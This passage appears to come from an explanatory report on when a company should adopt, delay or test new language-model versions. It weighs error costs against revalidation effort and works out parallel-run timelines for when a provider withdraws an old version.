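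Sometimes the old and new systems can run together permanently. For search, Irankhah and Arif combined the two ranked lists but still returned only ten passages. With one replacement on the Wikipedia questions, this cut the lost questions from 97 to 23, but it also cut the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. Keeping all the results from both lists eliminated the losses, though the language model might then have to read 20 passages instead of 10. Sheng and Lu had less success combining versions of a language model by sending risky tasks back to the old one.

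### Staying on the old version

The company can also decline the update. The old version's record keeps growing, the reviewers know how it tends to behave, and nobody has to retest it or rewrite its instructions.

A company that skips an update gives up its improvement, which in the 2,000-report example means 100 extra errors a month at 10,000 reports. If each error wastes half an hour, that is 50 hours a month. If a full revalidation takes 100 hours, the update saves that much time in two months, which is also the time between releases if there are six a year. On those figures, skipping every second update would waste about as much time through avoidable errors as it saved in testing. The company should update sooner if errors are more serious or the gain is larger, and wait if the new version misses leaks that the old one caught.

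Waiting to switch is harder to justify when the old version has a known weakness. Zhou notes that new ways of attacking language models keep appearing, and a version that the provider no longer improves may remain vulnerable to them. The work around the model also changes, so the company still needs to check a sample of the old version's decisions regularly.

When the provider withdraws the old version, testing the new one may take up much of the notice period. At 10,000 reports a month, a parallel run on 3,000 reports takes nine days, while a run on 30,000 takes three months, which is as much notice as Tursio had for one of its moves. A company that needs the more precise result of the larger run has to start running a likely successor before the provider announces a withdrawal date.
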